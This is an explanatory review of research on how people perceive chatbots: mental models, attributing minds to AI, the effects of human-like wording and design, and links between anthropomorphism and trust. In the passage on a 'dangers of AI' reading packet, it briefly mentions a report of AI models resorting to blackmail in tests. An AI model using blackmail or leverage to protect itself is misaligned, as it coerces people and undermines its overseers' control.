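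Six participants compared the chatbot to a person, such as an entry-level assistant, a coworker or a salesman. Some said it wanted to please them and so oversold its abilities. More participants compared it to other technology, including the autocomplete that suggests words as people type. The human comparisons were often as cautious as the technical ones. For example, the participant who thought of the chatbot as an entry-level assistant said this was why they checked everything it produced.

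A strategy can work even when the explanation for it is doubtful. One participant started a new conversation when the chatbot got stuck, so that it would "think from a fresh perspective". The model receives the earlier conversation as part of its input, so starting a new one removes whatever was leading it astray. The same participant believed that answer quality differed at night because fewer people were using the website. The study did not test this, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next anyway.

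Drawing can bring out ideas that people find hard to put into words. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to book a New York hotel through two chatbots, using invented personal details. Gemini searched through Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an extension from the travel company Expedia. The researchers stopped each booking just before the end and showed a picture of a confirmation instead. Participants then drew where they thought their information had gone, explaining the drawing as they worked.

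Wang and colleagues sorted the drawings and explanations into four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot. In one, called "Representation", the chatbot stands for the company that owns it. Someone with this model would presumably judge Google's chatbot by what they know of Google, regardless of how they think it composes its replies.

Participants had simple, similar ideas about the arrangement with Expedia and more complicated ones about Google's. They also trusted the Expedia arrangement more and worried less about it. This surprised the researchers, because people generally trust a company's own services more than a third party's. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the simpler mental model, but participants may instead have been reacting to Google itself, since many people already had opinions about it. The interviews covered 21 people and one pair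 of products, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

### How many people think a chatbot has a mind

The four explanations in the Searchlight poll did not include "it thinks about the question and works out an answer", so the poll cannot show how many people would describe a chatbot in human-like terms. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American adults who used LLMs, with a margin of error of about 5 points, that did ask about human-like qualities. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which Rainie directs, published the exact wording. The question asked about the LLM that people used most, and began "do you feel that it acts like it…"

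| "…acts like it" | Much of the time | Some of the time | At least a small amount | Not at all | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| understands you | 13% | 27% | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| shows the capacity to think and reason | 14% | 25% | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 7% | 18% | 17% | 33% | 24% |

Rainie's headline figures, 40% for understanding and 39% for thinking and reasoning, leave out the people who answered "at least a small amount". Including them raises the figures to 70% and 69%. Journalists could report either pair accurately, so a claim that "most users" or "a minority of users" think chatbots reason should include the cut-off.

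These answers don't directly measure belief in a mind, because the question was about how the LLM acts. Someone who is sure that an LLM has no mind can still agree that it acts as if it understands. Similarly, 69% in the survey said that their LLM acts, at least a little, as if it learns from its encounters with them, which can be literally true of a product that stores notes about its users.

Fewer people saw signs of emotion. About 22% said their LLM seems to express empathy at least occasionally, 11% said it seems to express sadness, and 7% said it seems to respond jealously. This fits the distinction in psychologists' rating scales between agency (thinking) and experience (feeling), with people readier to see the first than the second. Although 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, people can believe this of a machine without believing it has a mind, as many do of chess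 computers.

People can combine a mechanical explanation with human-like impressions. In the Searchlight poll, 94% chose one of the three mechanical explanations. In the Elon survey, 69% of users thought that the LLM acts, at least a little, as if it can think and reason. If 94% of the Elon users would also have chosen a mechanical explanation, then at least 63% of Elon users (94 + 69 − 100) would hold both views. The two surveys covered different people, so this is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that the "mechanistic" and "human-like" groups overlap.

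In September 2025 the polling company Verasight asked people more directly to what extent they believed that their main AI assistant has intentions. The main finding is the title of Verasight's page, *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*. Only 353 people answered, and the margin of error is nearly 7 points. The page describes the population as American adults, but Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, about the same survey, describes its 353 respondents as people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. If these are the same people, the finding may not hold for users in general.

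Older surveys show that many people believed in AI minds before the current models existed. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed about 3,500 Americans in three waves beginning in 2021. BroBible reported that a fifth of them believed AI was already sentient. The question was about AI in general, so people may have been thinking of robots or systems they had only read about.

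Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a much higher figure in a 2024 paper. They asked 300 Americans to place ChatGPT on a scale from clearly not having experiences to clearly having them, and 67% chose a point above the lowest. That group includes people who thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT has experiences but would not rule it out. The result is therefore compatible with Anthis and colleagues' finding that one-fifth gave a definite yes to a different question.

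*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) quotes people who described AI in their own words for a survey that year. Their answers include details that percentages can miss. One person calls AI "my best friend". Another, who lives in isolation because of ill health, calls it a technology product with "no real thoughts or feelings" that says what its user wants to hear, but still relies on it for company.

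## Whether describing AI differently changes what people believe

Surveys like the one by Cheng and colleagues cannot show whether a description of AI affects people's trust in it. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same system. Replacing only the human-like words in a text, while keeping its content, has barely changed readers' opinions. Descriptions that make a different claim, such as that a chatbot cares about its users, have had clearer effects, though not always on trust. In all these experiments the system stays the same, whereas *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) examines chatbots that behave in more human-like ways.

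### Changing the words in product descriptions

In 2024 Inie and colleagues tested their four categories of human-like wording by asking 954 people to choose between fictional products. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two surveillance drones and two legal information programs, and wrote two descriptions of fewer than 80 words for each product. In one version, the investment app IntelliTrade was an "intelligent" stock broker that "remembers" a customer's preferences and "understands" the news. In the other, it was an "automated" broker that "encodes" the preferences and "processes" the news.

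Participants compared products in pairs. In each pair, one product, picked at random for each participant, was described in human-like words and the other in plainer words. In the first of two studies, participants chose both the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use and the one they thought would give its users better output. In the second, each person answered only one of these questions.

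Participants chose the human-like descriptions in 51.0% of the 4,985 choices about personal trust and 50.9% of the 4,968 choices about output, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the wording made no difference. If the choices were independent of one another, the true share for personal trust is probably between 49.6% and 52.4%, so any average effect was small.

Some products were exceptions. In the personal trust choices, participants picked the human-like version about 56% of the time for recommendation apps and for personal assistants. They picked the plainer version 57% of the time for drones in the first study, but only about half the time in the second. Inie and colleagues described the recommendation apps and assistants as thinkers in the first study and as agents in the second. When they described tutoring and shopping apps as thinkers instead, the preference for the human-like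 version disappeared, so it seems to depend more on the product than on the kind of wording.

Chance may explain some of these exceptions. With eight pairs, two questions and two studies, there were 32 comparisons, and one or two would be expected to reach the 5% significance threshold by chance. Five reached it, but only the preference for human-like personal assistants did so in both studies. Age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference, but the direction was inconsistent. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like descriptions, while those over 65 strongly preferred the plainer ones. These groups had only 26 and 37 members.

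Asking people to choose between two products also limits how much wording can affect their answers. In the first study, 81% of participants trusted the shopping app Shoppr over its rival both when Shoppr's description was human-like and when it was plainer. Most presumably chose based on what the apps did. Other participants wrote that they distrusted both products in a pair and chose the one that could do less damage, so their choices do not show how much they trusted it.

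A few readers misunderstood the plainer descriptions. In one, the email assistant Cameron ran on "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence". A participant who chose it wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another thought a legal program would be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", although Inie and colleagues had only changed that term to "weighted networks". These readers trusted the products more because they did not recognize them as AI. Nobody counted how many people made this mistake, but critics who want to replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation" risk causing it.

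The experiment compared descriptions with more and less human-like wording, because the researchers removed only the category they were testing from the plainer versions. Both descriptions of a driverless truck, for example, included the phrase "never gets tired or distracted."

Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested the effect of a single word in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. They gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios involving AI in cars and complete a questionnaire about accepting the technology. "Trustworthy" is arguably the more human-like label, since people usually call a friend trustworthy and a watch reliable. According to a 2026 paper by Betty Li Hou and others, neither this experiment nor the one with fictional products found that the wording changed judgments of AI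 products overall, though both suggest that effects may depend on the technology, the wording and the outcome.

### Changing the words in whole articles

A product description takes less than a minute to read, so its wording may have little time to change what readers believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used packets of seven or eight pages. They took excerpts from published articles, three about LLMs and three about recommendation systems, and produced two versions of each packet, one with human-like language and one with plainer language. Their final sample was 815 Americans with no background in computer science, recruited between January and May 2026. It excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

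The researchers made two kinds of edit. They replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also described the system as something people use instead of something that acts, so "the model performs a task" became "the model is used to perform a task". In an article about how little researchers understand LLMs, "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them".

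Participants answered questions before and after reading. The topics were who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues calculated the effect of the wording for each of 13 outcomes as

effect of wording = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plainer version)

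Among people who read about LLMs, the average rating on the question about society rose by 0.13 points with both the human-like and the plainer articles, so the measured effect of the human-like wording was zero.

The researchers used Bayes factors to find out whether such results were evidence of no effect or only a failure to find one. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A factor of 8 in favor of "no effect" means the results are eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

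Hou and colleagues treat Bayes factors below 3 as inconclusive and those above 10 as strong evidence. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive, with a factor of 1.8.

These figures depend on how large an effect the wording is assumed to have, because that assumption is needed to calculate how probable the data would be if there were an effect. Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. When they analyzed each technology separately under this assumption, 17 of the 26 results favored no effect. When they halved the assumed effect, only 5 did, and the other 21 were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that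 one session of human-like wording does not shift opinions by half a point, but much weaker evidence against a shift of a quarter of a point.

The results on responsibility bear on the critics' argument that human-like wording shifts blame from companies to "the AI". Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they were for various harms. The Bayes factors favored no effect of wording on the ranking of the AI (7.3) or of the developer or deployer (6.4). However, all participants read the same accounts of the harms, and these were somewhat human-like. In one, a chatbot "gives incorrect information" to a restaurant's customer. The experiment therefore tested whether earlier reading influences later judgments of blame, not whether people blame a company less when the report of an accident describes the chatbot as the one acting.

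Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop in which people who read human-like wording start to use it themselves. Participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. For articles about LLMs, there was strong evidence (a factor of 18) that the two versions did not differ in their effect on people's writing. For articles about recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive.

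### Changing the message

To check whether any text could change people's views of AI in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another group a packet about the dangers of AI. It contained excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and Anthropic's report on models that resorted to blackmail in tests. In this group, 97 people read the packet carefully enough to be included.

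These readers' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37). The drop in confidence probably understates the effect, because the testing questions after the reading differed from those before it, and confidence in the other four groups rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. The evidence favored no change in how people ranked users and developers for blame, and it was inconclusive on most other outcomes.

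The readers of this packet also used more human-like phrases when describing the chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own threshold. If the effect is real, reading about what AI might do affects the words people use more than the wording of an ordinary article does.

A much shorter message can also change how people rate a chatbot. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try out a chatbot as a mental health companion. According to Scientific American, they told one group that the program had no motives and merely completed text, and another that its makers had trained it to have empathy. They warned a third group that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service.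 About half the participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an LLM that predates ChatGPT, and the rest to a version of ELIZA. The table shows the participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the researchers said about the AI | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: empathetic | ELIZA: trustworthy | ELIZA: empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
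| It has no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 2.02 | 1.62 |

With GPT-3, people who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental health advice higher than the "no motives" group did (4.52 against 3.65), although everyone used the same program. With ELIZA, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. ELIZA's replies were repetitive and often made no sense, and describing it as empathetic could not make up for that. GPT-3's replies were good enough to fit more than one account of its motives.

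With GPT-3, people told the chatbot was "caring" trusted it more than the "no motives" group did, and people told it was "manipulative" trusted it less. Both words attribute human intentions to a program, so a human-like description can raise or lower trust, depending on which human quality it mentions.

People did not always believe what the researchers told them about the AI. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told it was caring came to see it that way, and 79% of those told it had no motives saw it as neutral. Of those warned that it was manipulative, 44% believed the warning according to MIT News, and 24% according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). By either figure, most of the people who were warned decided after talking to the AI that it was not manipulative.

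MIT News also describes a feedback loop in which people who think the chatbot is caring write to it more warmly, and it answers more warmly in turn. The paper's supplementary data support a negative loop better than this positive one. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative, according to both programs that scored the tone. Among those who thought it was caring, only the chatbot's messages became more positive, and only according to one of the two programs. For this analysis, the researchers grouped people by what they thought after the conversation, not by what they had been told beforehand, so some people may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation went badly.

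### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* describes a test of three broader messages about LLMs. In November 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, with similar introductions and explanations of how LLMs learn from data.

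The "machine" video explained how an LLM predicts one word after another. The "tool" video listed uses for LLMs and gave advice, such as including relevant details in a request. In the "companion" video, the narrator compared talking to an LLM to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The LLM appeared as a robot in this video and as a box in the other two.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change the ratings, so a short explanation of word prediction did not make people see less of a mind in LLMs.

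A video described an LLM as a friend who cares, yet emotional ratings rose by only about half a point on average and stayed near the bottom of the scale. That average could hide large changes in a few people, since one viewer in ten moving up by five points would produce the same rise.

Some participants may have just repeated what they had heard. To check this, Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, and the effect remained. This is some of the best evidence for the spillover that critics warn about, but it is not conclusive, since participants could also have guessed what answers the researchers hoped to see.

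The companion video led people to see the most mind in LLMs, but its viewers trusted LLMs' output the least. They averaged 4.31 on a single question about trust, while the tool group, whose video presented LLMs as instruments, averaged the highest at 4.77. People in the tool and machine groups were also more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video), though the tool video's advice may explain some of that group's confidence. The machine group had more positive feelings about LLMs than people who saw no video, so the mechanistic description did not put people off.

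Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their capacity ratings, with an average confidence of 4.95, compared with 4.47 for those who saw no video. A viewer of the companion video could therefore come away believing more strongly that an LLM has a mind, and probably feeling more confident in that belief.

### Whether a description changes reliance

In a second study, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and then measured reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, in Jamaica. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional LLM system called Theta, which the researchers had generated in advance.

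Half of Theta's answers were correct. Half contradicted themselves, independently of whether they were correct. For example, one answer said that people can dive at Port Royal and later that the authorities had completely banned diving there.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no reliable difference. The agreement rates were 76.6% for the companion group, 75.1% for the machine group, 74.4% for the tool group and 75.8% for people who saw no video. Presenting an LLM as a caring friend did not lead people to accept more of its answers, at least on trivia.

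The machine video did make people more cautious about contradictions. All groups accepted fewer of the answers that contradicted themselves, but the machine group accepted 57%, compared with roughly 64% in the other groups. The machine group still accepted 87% of the consistent answers, so it had not become more suspicious of Theta in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant.

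Vigilance of this kind does not guarantee better answers. Half the self-contradictory answers were correct, and each question had only two options, so rejecting a correct answer meant choosing the wrong one. If people could not tell which of these answers were correct, someone who accepted all of them would expect to get 50% right. Someone who accepted 57% of them would expect

(0.57 × 0.5) + (0.43 × 0.5) = 0.5

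which is also 50%. The benefit would come outside the experiment, where a person who notices a contradiction can look the matter up. Theta's answers came without sources, and participants could only write down a follow-up question. The machine video may be a useful warning to someone like the lawyers in *Mata*, but an invented citation need not contain any contradiction for them to notice.

### Why the results differ

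Hou and colleagues found almost no effect of human-like language in articles, while Chen and colleagues found a repeatable effect in videos. These results seem to disagree, but the companion video also stated that LLMs have social intelligence, empathy and compassion, and recommended them as company for lonely people. The rewritten articles used phrases such as "how they think" only in passing, to describe a system whose workings researchers don't understand, and both versions of an article made nearly the same claims.

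The machine video also suggests that the claims mattered more than the verbs. Its message was that LLMs predict words, and it did not raise the ratings of mental capacities even though its narrator used human-like expressions, saying that LLMs "learn" and "pay attention" to context.

The experiments also measured different things. Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, blame, safety testing and society, but not whether an LLM can think, remember or feel. A human-like article could change a reader's ideas about an LLM's mind without changing their view of who is to blame for a wrong answer. Nobody knows whether the companion video would have changed opinions about AI replacing teachers. The different results could therefore come from a stronger message or a more sensitive measure, and the existing data cannot show which. Researchers could test this by giving readers of the rewritten articles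 the 40 capacity questions, and viewers of the videos the questions about society. If the articles left the capacity ratings unchanged as well, the stronger message would be the better explanation.

It is also hard to change the words without changing the message. In many articles, "the model processes the problem" is a fair substitute for "the model thinks about the problem", because the writer meant little by "thinks". But "it truly cares about you" has no such substitute, since a plainer version, such as "it produces sympathetic replies", makes a weaker claim. Researchers who try to preserve a text's meaning are therefore likely to test the human-like words that add least to it, which are not the ones that most worry the critics.

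Critics can still argue from these results that an advertisement promising a caring companion will give some people mistaken ideas. The results give less support to the idea that ordinary verbs such as "learns" and "answers" do the same, or that human-like descriptions generally raise trust. In the experiments that measured trust, people trusted an AI more when it was described as caring than when it was described neutrally, and less when it was described as manipulative. They also trusted it less when it was described as a companion than when it was described as a tool.

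### What one session can and cannot show

All these experiments lasted a single session, but people read and hear about AI for years. In the experiment with articles, 89% of participants had already used a chatbot. Suppose that each human-like article changes a reader's beliefs slightly, and that the average participant had already read 200 of them. Three more articles would then make almost no difference, because both groups would arrive with nearly all of the accumulated effect. The result would look the same if the wording had never had any effect. Hou and colleagues accept that effects may build up over time, and add that even small ones could matter when very many people read about AI.

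The effects researchers found may not last. Participants rated LLMs soon after watching the companion video, and nobody asked them again a week later. Using a chatbot may also weaken the video's effect. In the August 2025 study, people who rated cognitive capacities right after the companion video gave an average of 5.83, compared with 5.41 for those who first worked through Theta's answers. Half of those answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so a more accurate chatbot might not have had this effect and could even have reinforced the video.

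The only evidence about longer periods comes from comparing the two samples in the video experiments. Across the five cognitive capacities that both studies covered, such as reasoning and remembering, average ratings fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed (2.14 and 2.19). The models improved over those nine months, and people had more opportunity to read human-like descriptions of them. If such descriptions steadily raised people's estimates of what LLMs can do, the cognitive ratings should have risen. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology, which may have outweighed any effect of the descriptions. The samples also differed, because the researchers screened people by their knowledge of AI in the first study and by how often they used LLMs in the second.

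## Whether seeing a mind in a chatbot leads people to trust it more

Whether people trust a chatbot more when they see a mind in it seems to depend on which mental qualities they see. People who think a chatbot is intelligent take its advice more often, but people who think it is conscious do not. Critics of human-like language expect people who see a mind in a chatbot to trust it too much, but viewers of the companion video saw the most mind in LLMs and trusted them least. In the metaphor study, warmth and competence predicted trust better than human-likeness did.

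### A car with a name and a voice

An experiment with cars provided much of the early support for the idea that people trust a machine more when they see a mind in it. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes the 2014 study, in which Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put young adults in a driving simulator. Some drove the car themselves, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. The third group trusted the car most.

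Trusting a car more because it has a name seems misplaced, since a name doesn't affect how well the car drives. But passengers can also learn from a voice what the car is about to do, which would be a reasonable ground for trusting it. Passengers may have thought the talking car was cleverer, friendlier or both, and the experiment could not separate these impressions.

### Intelligence and feelings

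Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured the two kinds of quality separately. In July and August 2024, they gave 410 American adults two tasks in random order. One was a 40-question quiz about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. These answers actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice's accuracy.

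In the other task, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other capacities. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten intellectual capacities, such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for the ten feelings, such as happiness and fear. For consciousness, 43% of participants chose the lowest rating, and half chose 6 or less.

When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of rating among people who saw no feelings in it. People who rated its feelings higher tended to switch less. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one.

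People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said in a questionnaire that they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not act on this trust in the quiz.

Switching more often did not make participants' answers more accurate. The advice and the participants' own first answers were each right about 62% of the time. When two equally accurate answers to a two-option question conflict, each is right half the time, so switching was as likely to hurt as to help. Final accuracy was 63%. People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT therefore relied on it more, but not more appropriately. Current chatbots would presumably do much better on such a quiz, and switching would then usually be wise.

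Colombatto and colleagues conclude that attributing intelligence "enhanced trust", but they measured people's opinions without trying to change them. Their data suggest another possible explanation for part of the negative link between seeing feelings in ChatGPT and taking its advice. People who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took its advice less, perhaps because they want something other than facts from a chatbot.

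Trust also has several parts. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a post with an AI assistant beside it, then asked about the assistant's ability, its integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles) and its benevolence (whether it acts in the user's interest). People who thought the assistant was more intelligent trusted it more in all three ways. When the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, people who saw it as more human-like rated only its benevolence reliably higher. These are correlations too. The researchers randomized only whether the assistant displayed one function or three and whether it gave a reason for its output, and neither change reliably affected how intelligent people thought it was.

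### Warmth and competence

Researchers can better test cause and effect by changing how the chatbot behaves. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people from the Los Angeles area (average age 21) each talk 18 times to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions set two of the chatbot's qualities to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For 58 participants, these were warmth and competence. For the other 57, they were cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

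| Quality | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no reliable change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no reliable change |

Competence greatly increased trust without making the chatbot seem more human, while affective empathy made it seem more human without increasing trust. This fits the results from the population quiz.

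However, about 85% of the gain from competence came between the minimal and medium levels. A chatbot told to be minimally competent presumably gives poor answers, and people are right to distrust it. Between the medium and maximal levels, competence added only 0.34 points of trust and warmth added about 0.06. So warmth and competence may make little difference to trust in chatbots that are already good.

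Colombatto and colleagues thought that feelings might matter more when people ask for advice about relationships than about populations. Kadambi and colleagues assigned each participant one of four topics (biology, American history, healthy living or relationships) and report in their summary that personal topics strengthened the effects. But in their detailed results, topic explained little, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

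### Human-like design

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether design choices such as a chatbot's name and emojis affect trust. They gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name (Alex, in English), wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and used a neutral, factual tone.

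People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher on human-likeness, on a five-point scale, but not reliably higher on intelligence, competence or consciousness. They also sent it more messages. To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return:

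participant's final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

If a participant sent 40 of their 100 points, the chatbot would receive three times as many, 120. The participant would finish with 120 points if it returned half and 60 if it returned nothing. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to get as many points as it could. They sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. Across the comparisons between versions, the data were 12 to 35 times as likely if the design made no difference as if it made one.

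This game tests whether people expect generosity from the chatbot, which is closer to benevolence than to ability. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that human-likeness should matter most for this kind of trust, but it made no difference in the game. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people's opinion of the chatbot's competence had not changed. Three of the four researchers work for Google, and the fourth did the research while there. They limited the conversations to everyday topics such as food, so the result may not hold for someone who wants medical advice or is in distress.

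A 2026 systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, covers five studies of human-like qualities. Four were experiments, several of which found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. The fifth was a survey of people who already used a voice assistant, and those who saw it as more human-like trusted its integrity more. In one of the experiments, warmth increased trust more than competence did when the chatbot seemed human, and the reverse was true when it seemed like a machine.

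Other experiments have found that human-like design raises trust. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* lists several in which people trusted a voice more than text, and describes a customer-service program that people trusted more when it called itself "I" and paused before replying. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chatbots that differed in how human they looked and whether they replied with empathy. Looking more human and replying with empathy both raised stated trust, and the effect of appearance was very large by the standards of psychology. But every participant rated all the versions, so they could compare them and guess what the researchers expected. Most people use a chatbot without comparing it to other versions, as participants did in the experiment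 with the points.

### Correlation and cause

Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies of robots and software with 18,878 participants, and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, combined 40 publications on chatbots and also found a positive link. They selected publications that reported correlations or figures they could convert into correlations. Combining many correlations gives a more precise estimate, but it does not show which factor influences the other.

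*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) shows the difference between a correlation and an effect most clearly. In this experiment, 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code, and a friendly or machine-like style. On a seven-point scale, people rated the fully human-like version 0.57 points more human-like than the fully machine-like one, but trust did not reliably differ among the eight versions. Across all participants, however, those who rated the chatbot as more human-like also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust based on warmth and care.

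Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism makes advice seem less risky by increasing both kinds of trust. This conclusion relies on the correlations, since the part of the study they randomized did not change trust. But the experiment is also weak evidence that human-likeness has no effect. Suppose that the whole 0.59 correlation arose because human-likeness causes trust. The most human-like design should then have raised trust by

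difference in human-likeness × correlation × (spread of trust ÷ spread of human-likeness)

which is 0.57 × 0.59 × (1.15 ÷ 1.64), or about 0.24 points. Each version had only about 157 users, and two groups of that size would differ by 0.13 points or more about a third of the time even if the design had no effect. A comparison of the two versions would therefore have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting the expected difference.

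Trust could instead lead people to see a chatbot as more human-like. Participants answered all these questions after the conversation, so liking the advice might have led some of them to rate the chatbot as more human-like. Some people also give high ratings to everything.

Another possibility is that people who use chatbots a lot both trust them and see them as human-like. If heavy use were the only reason for the link, the correlation it produced would be

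correlation of use with trust × correlation of use with human-likeness

In the metaphor study, frequency of use, demographic details and the date together explained only 12% of the variation in trust, so the correlation between frequency of use and trust was at most √0.12, or about 0.35. Even if frequency of use predicted human-likeness perfectly, it could produce a correlation of only about 0.35 between human-likeness and trust, which is lower than both correlations Reani and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the metaphor study asked about trust in AI generally, but it suggests that heavy use is not the whole explanation.

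Direct evidence on heavy users is mixed. In the study with the population quiz, people who used chatbots more did not take more advice or see more consciousness in ChatGPT. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings of human-likeness did not depend on how much people had used AI before. But an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT.

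### Differences between countries

Before their experiment on design, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes and rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

Overall, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. That is hard to reconcile with the very low ratings Americans gave ChatGPT in the population quiz study, even allowing for the different countries. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% how fast it replied. Many people may therefore have had no opinion about its consciousness until they saw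 the rating scale.

The effects of design also seemed to differ by country. In Brazil, human-like versions of the chatbot raised people's reported trust in it. In Japan, the version with the name, emojis and informal style, but without the extra empathy, lowered reported trust. One suggested explanation is that Japanese users are more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice when friendliness seems false.

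The evidence for these differences is thin. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Six countries, six outcomes and three comparisons for each gave 108 results, of which about five would be statistically significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory, but their main conclusion, that the effects of human-like design depend on culture, relies on them. They also write in the paper's summary that human-like design raised anthropomorphism in every country, but the most human-like version had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

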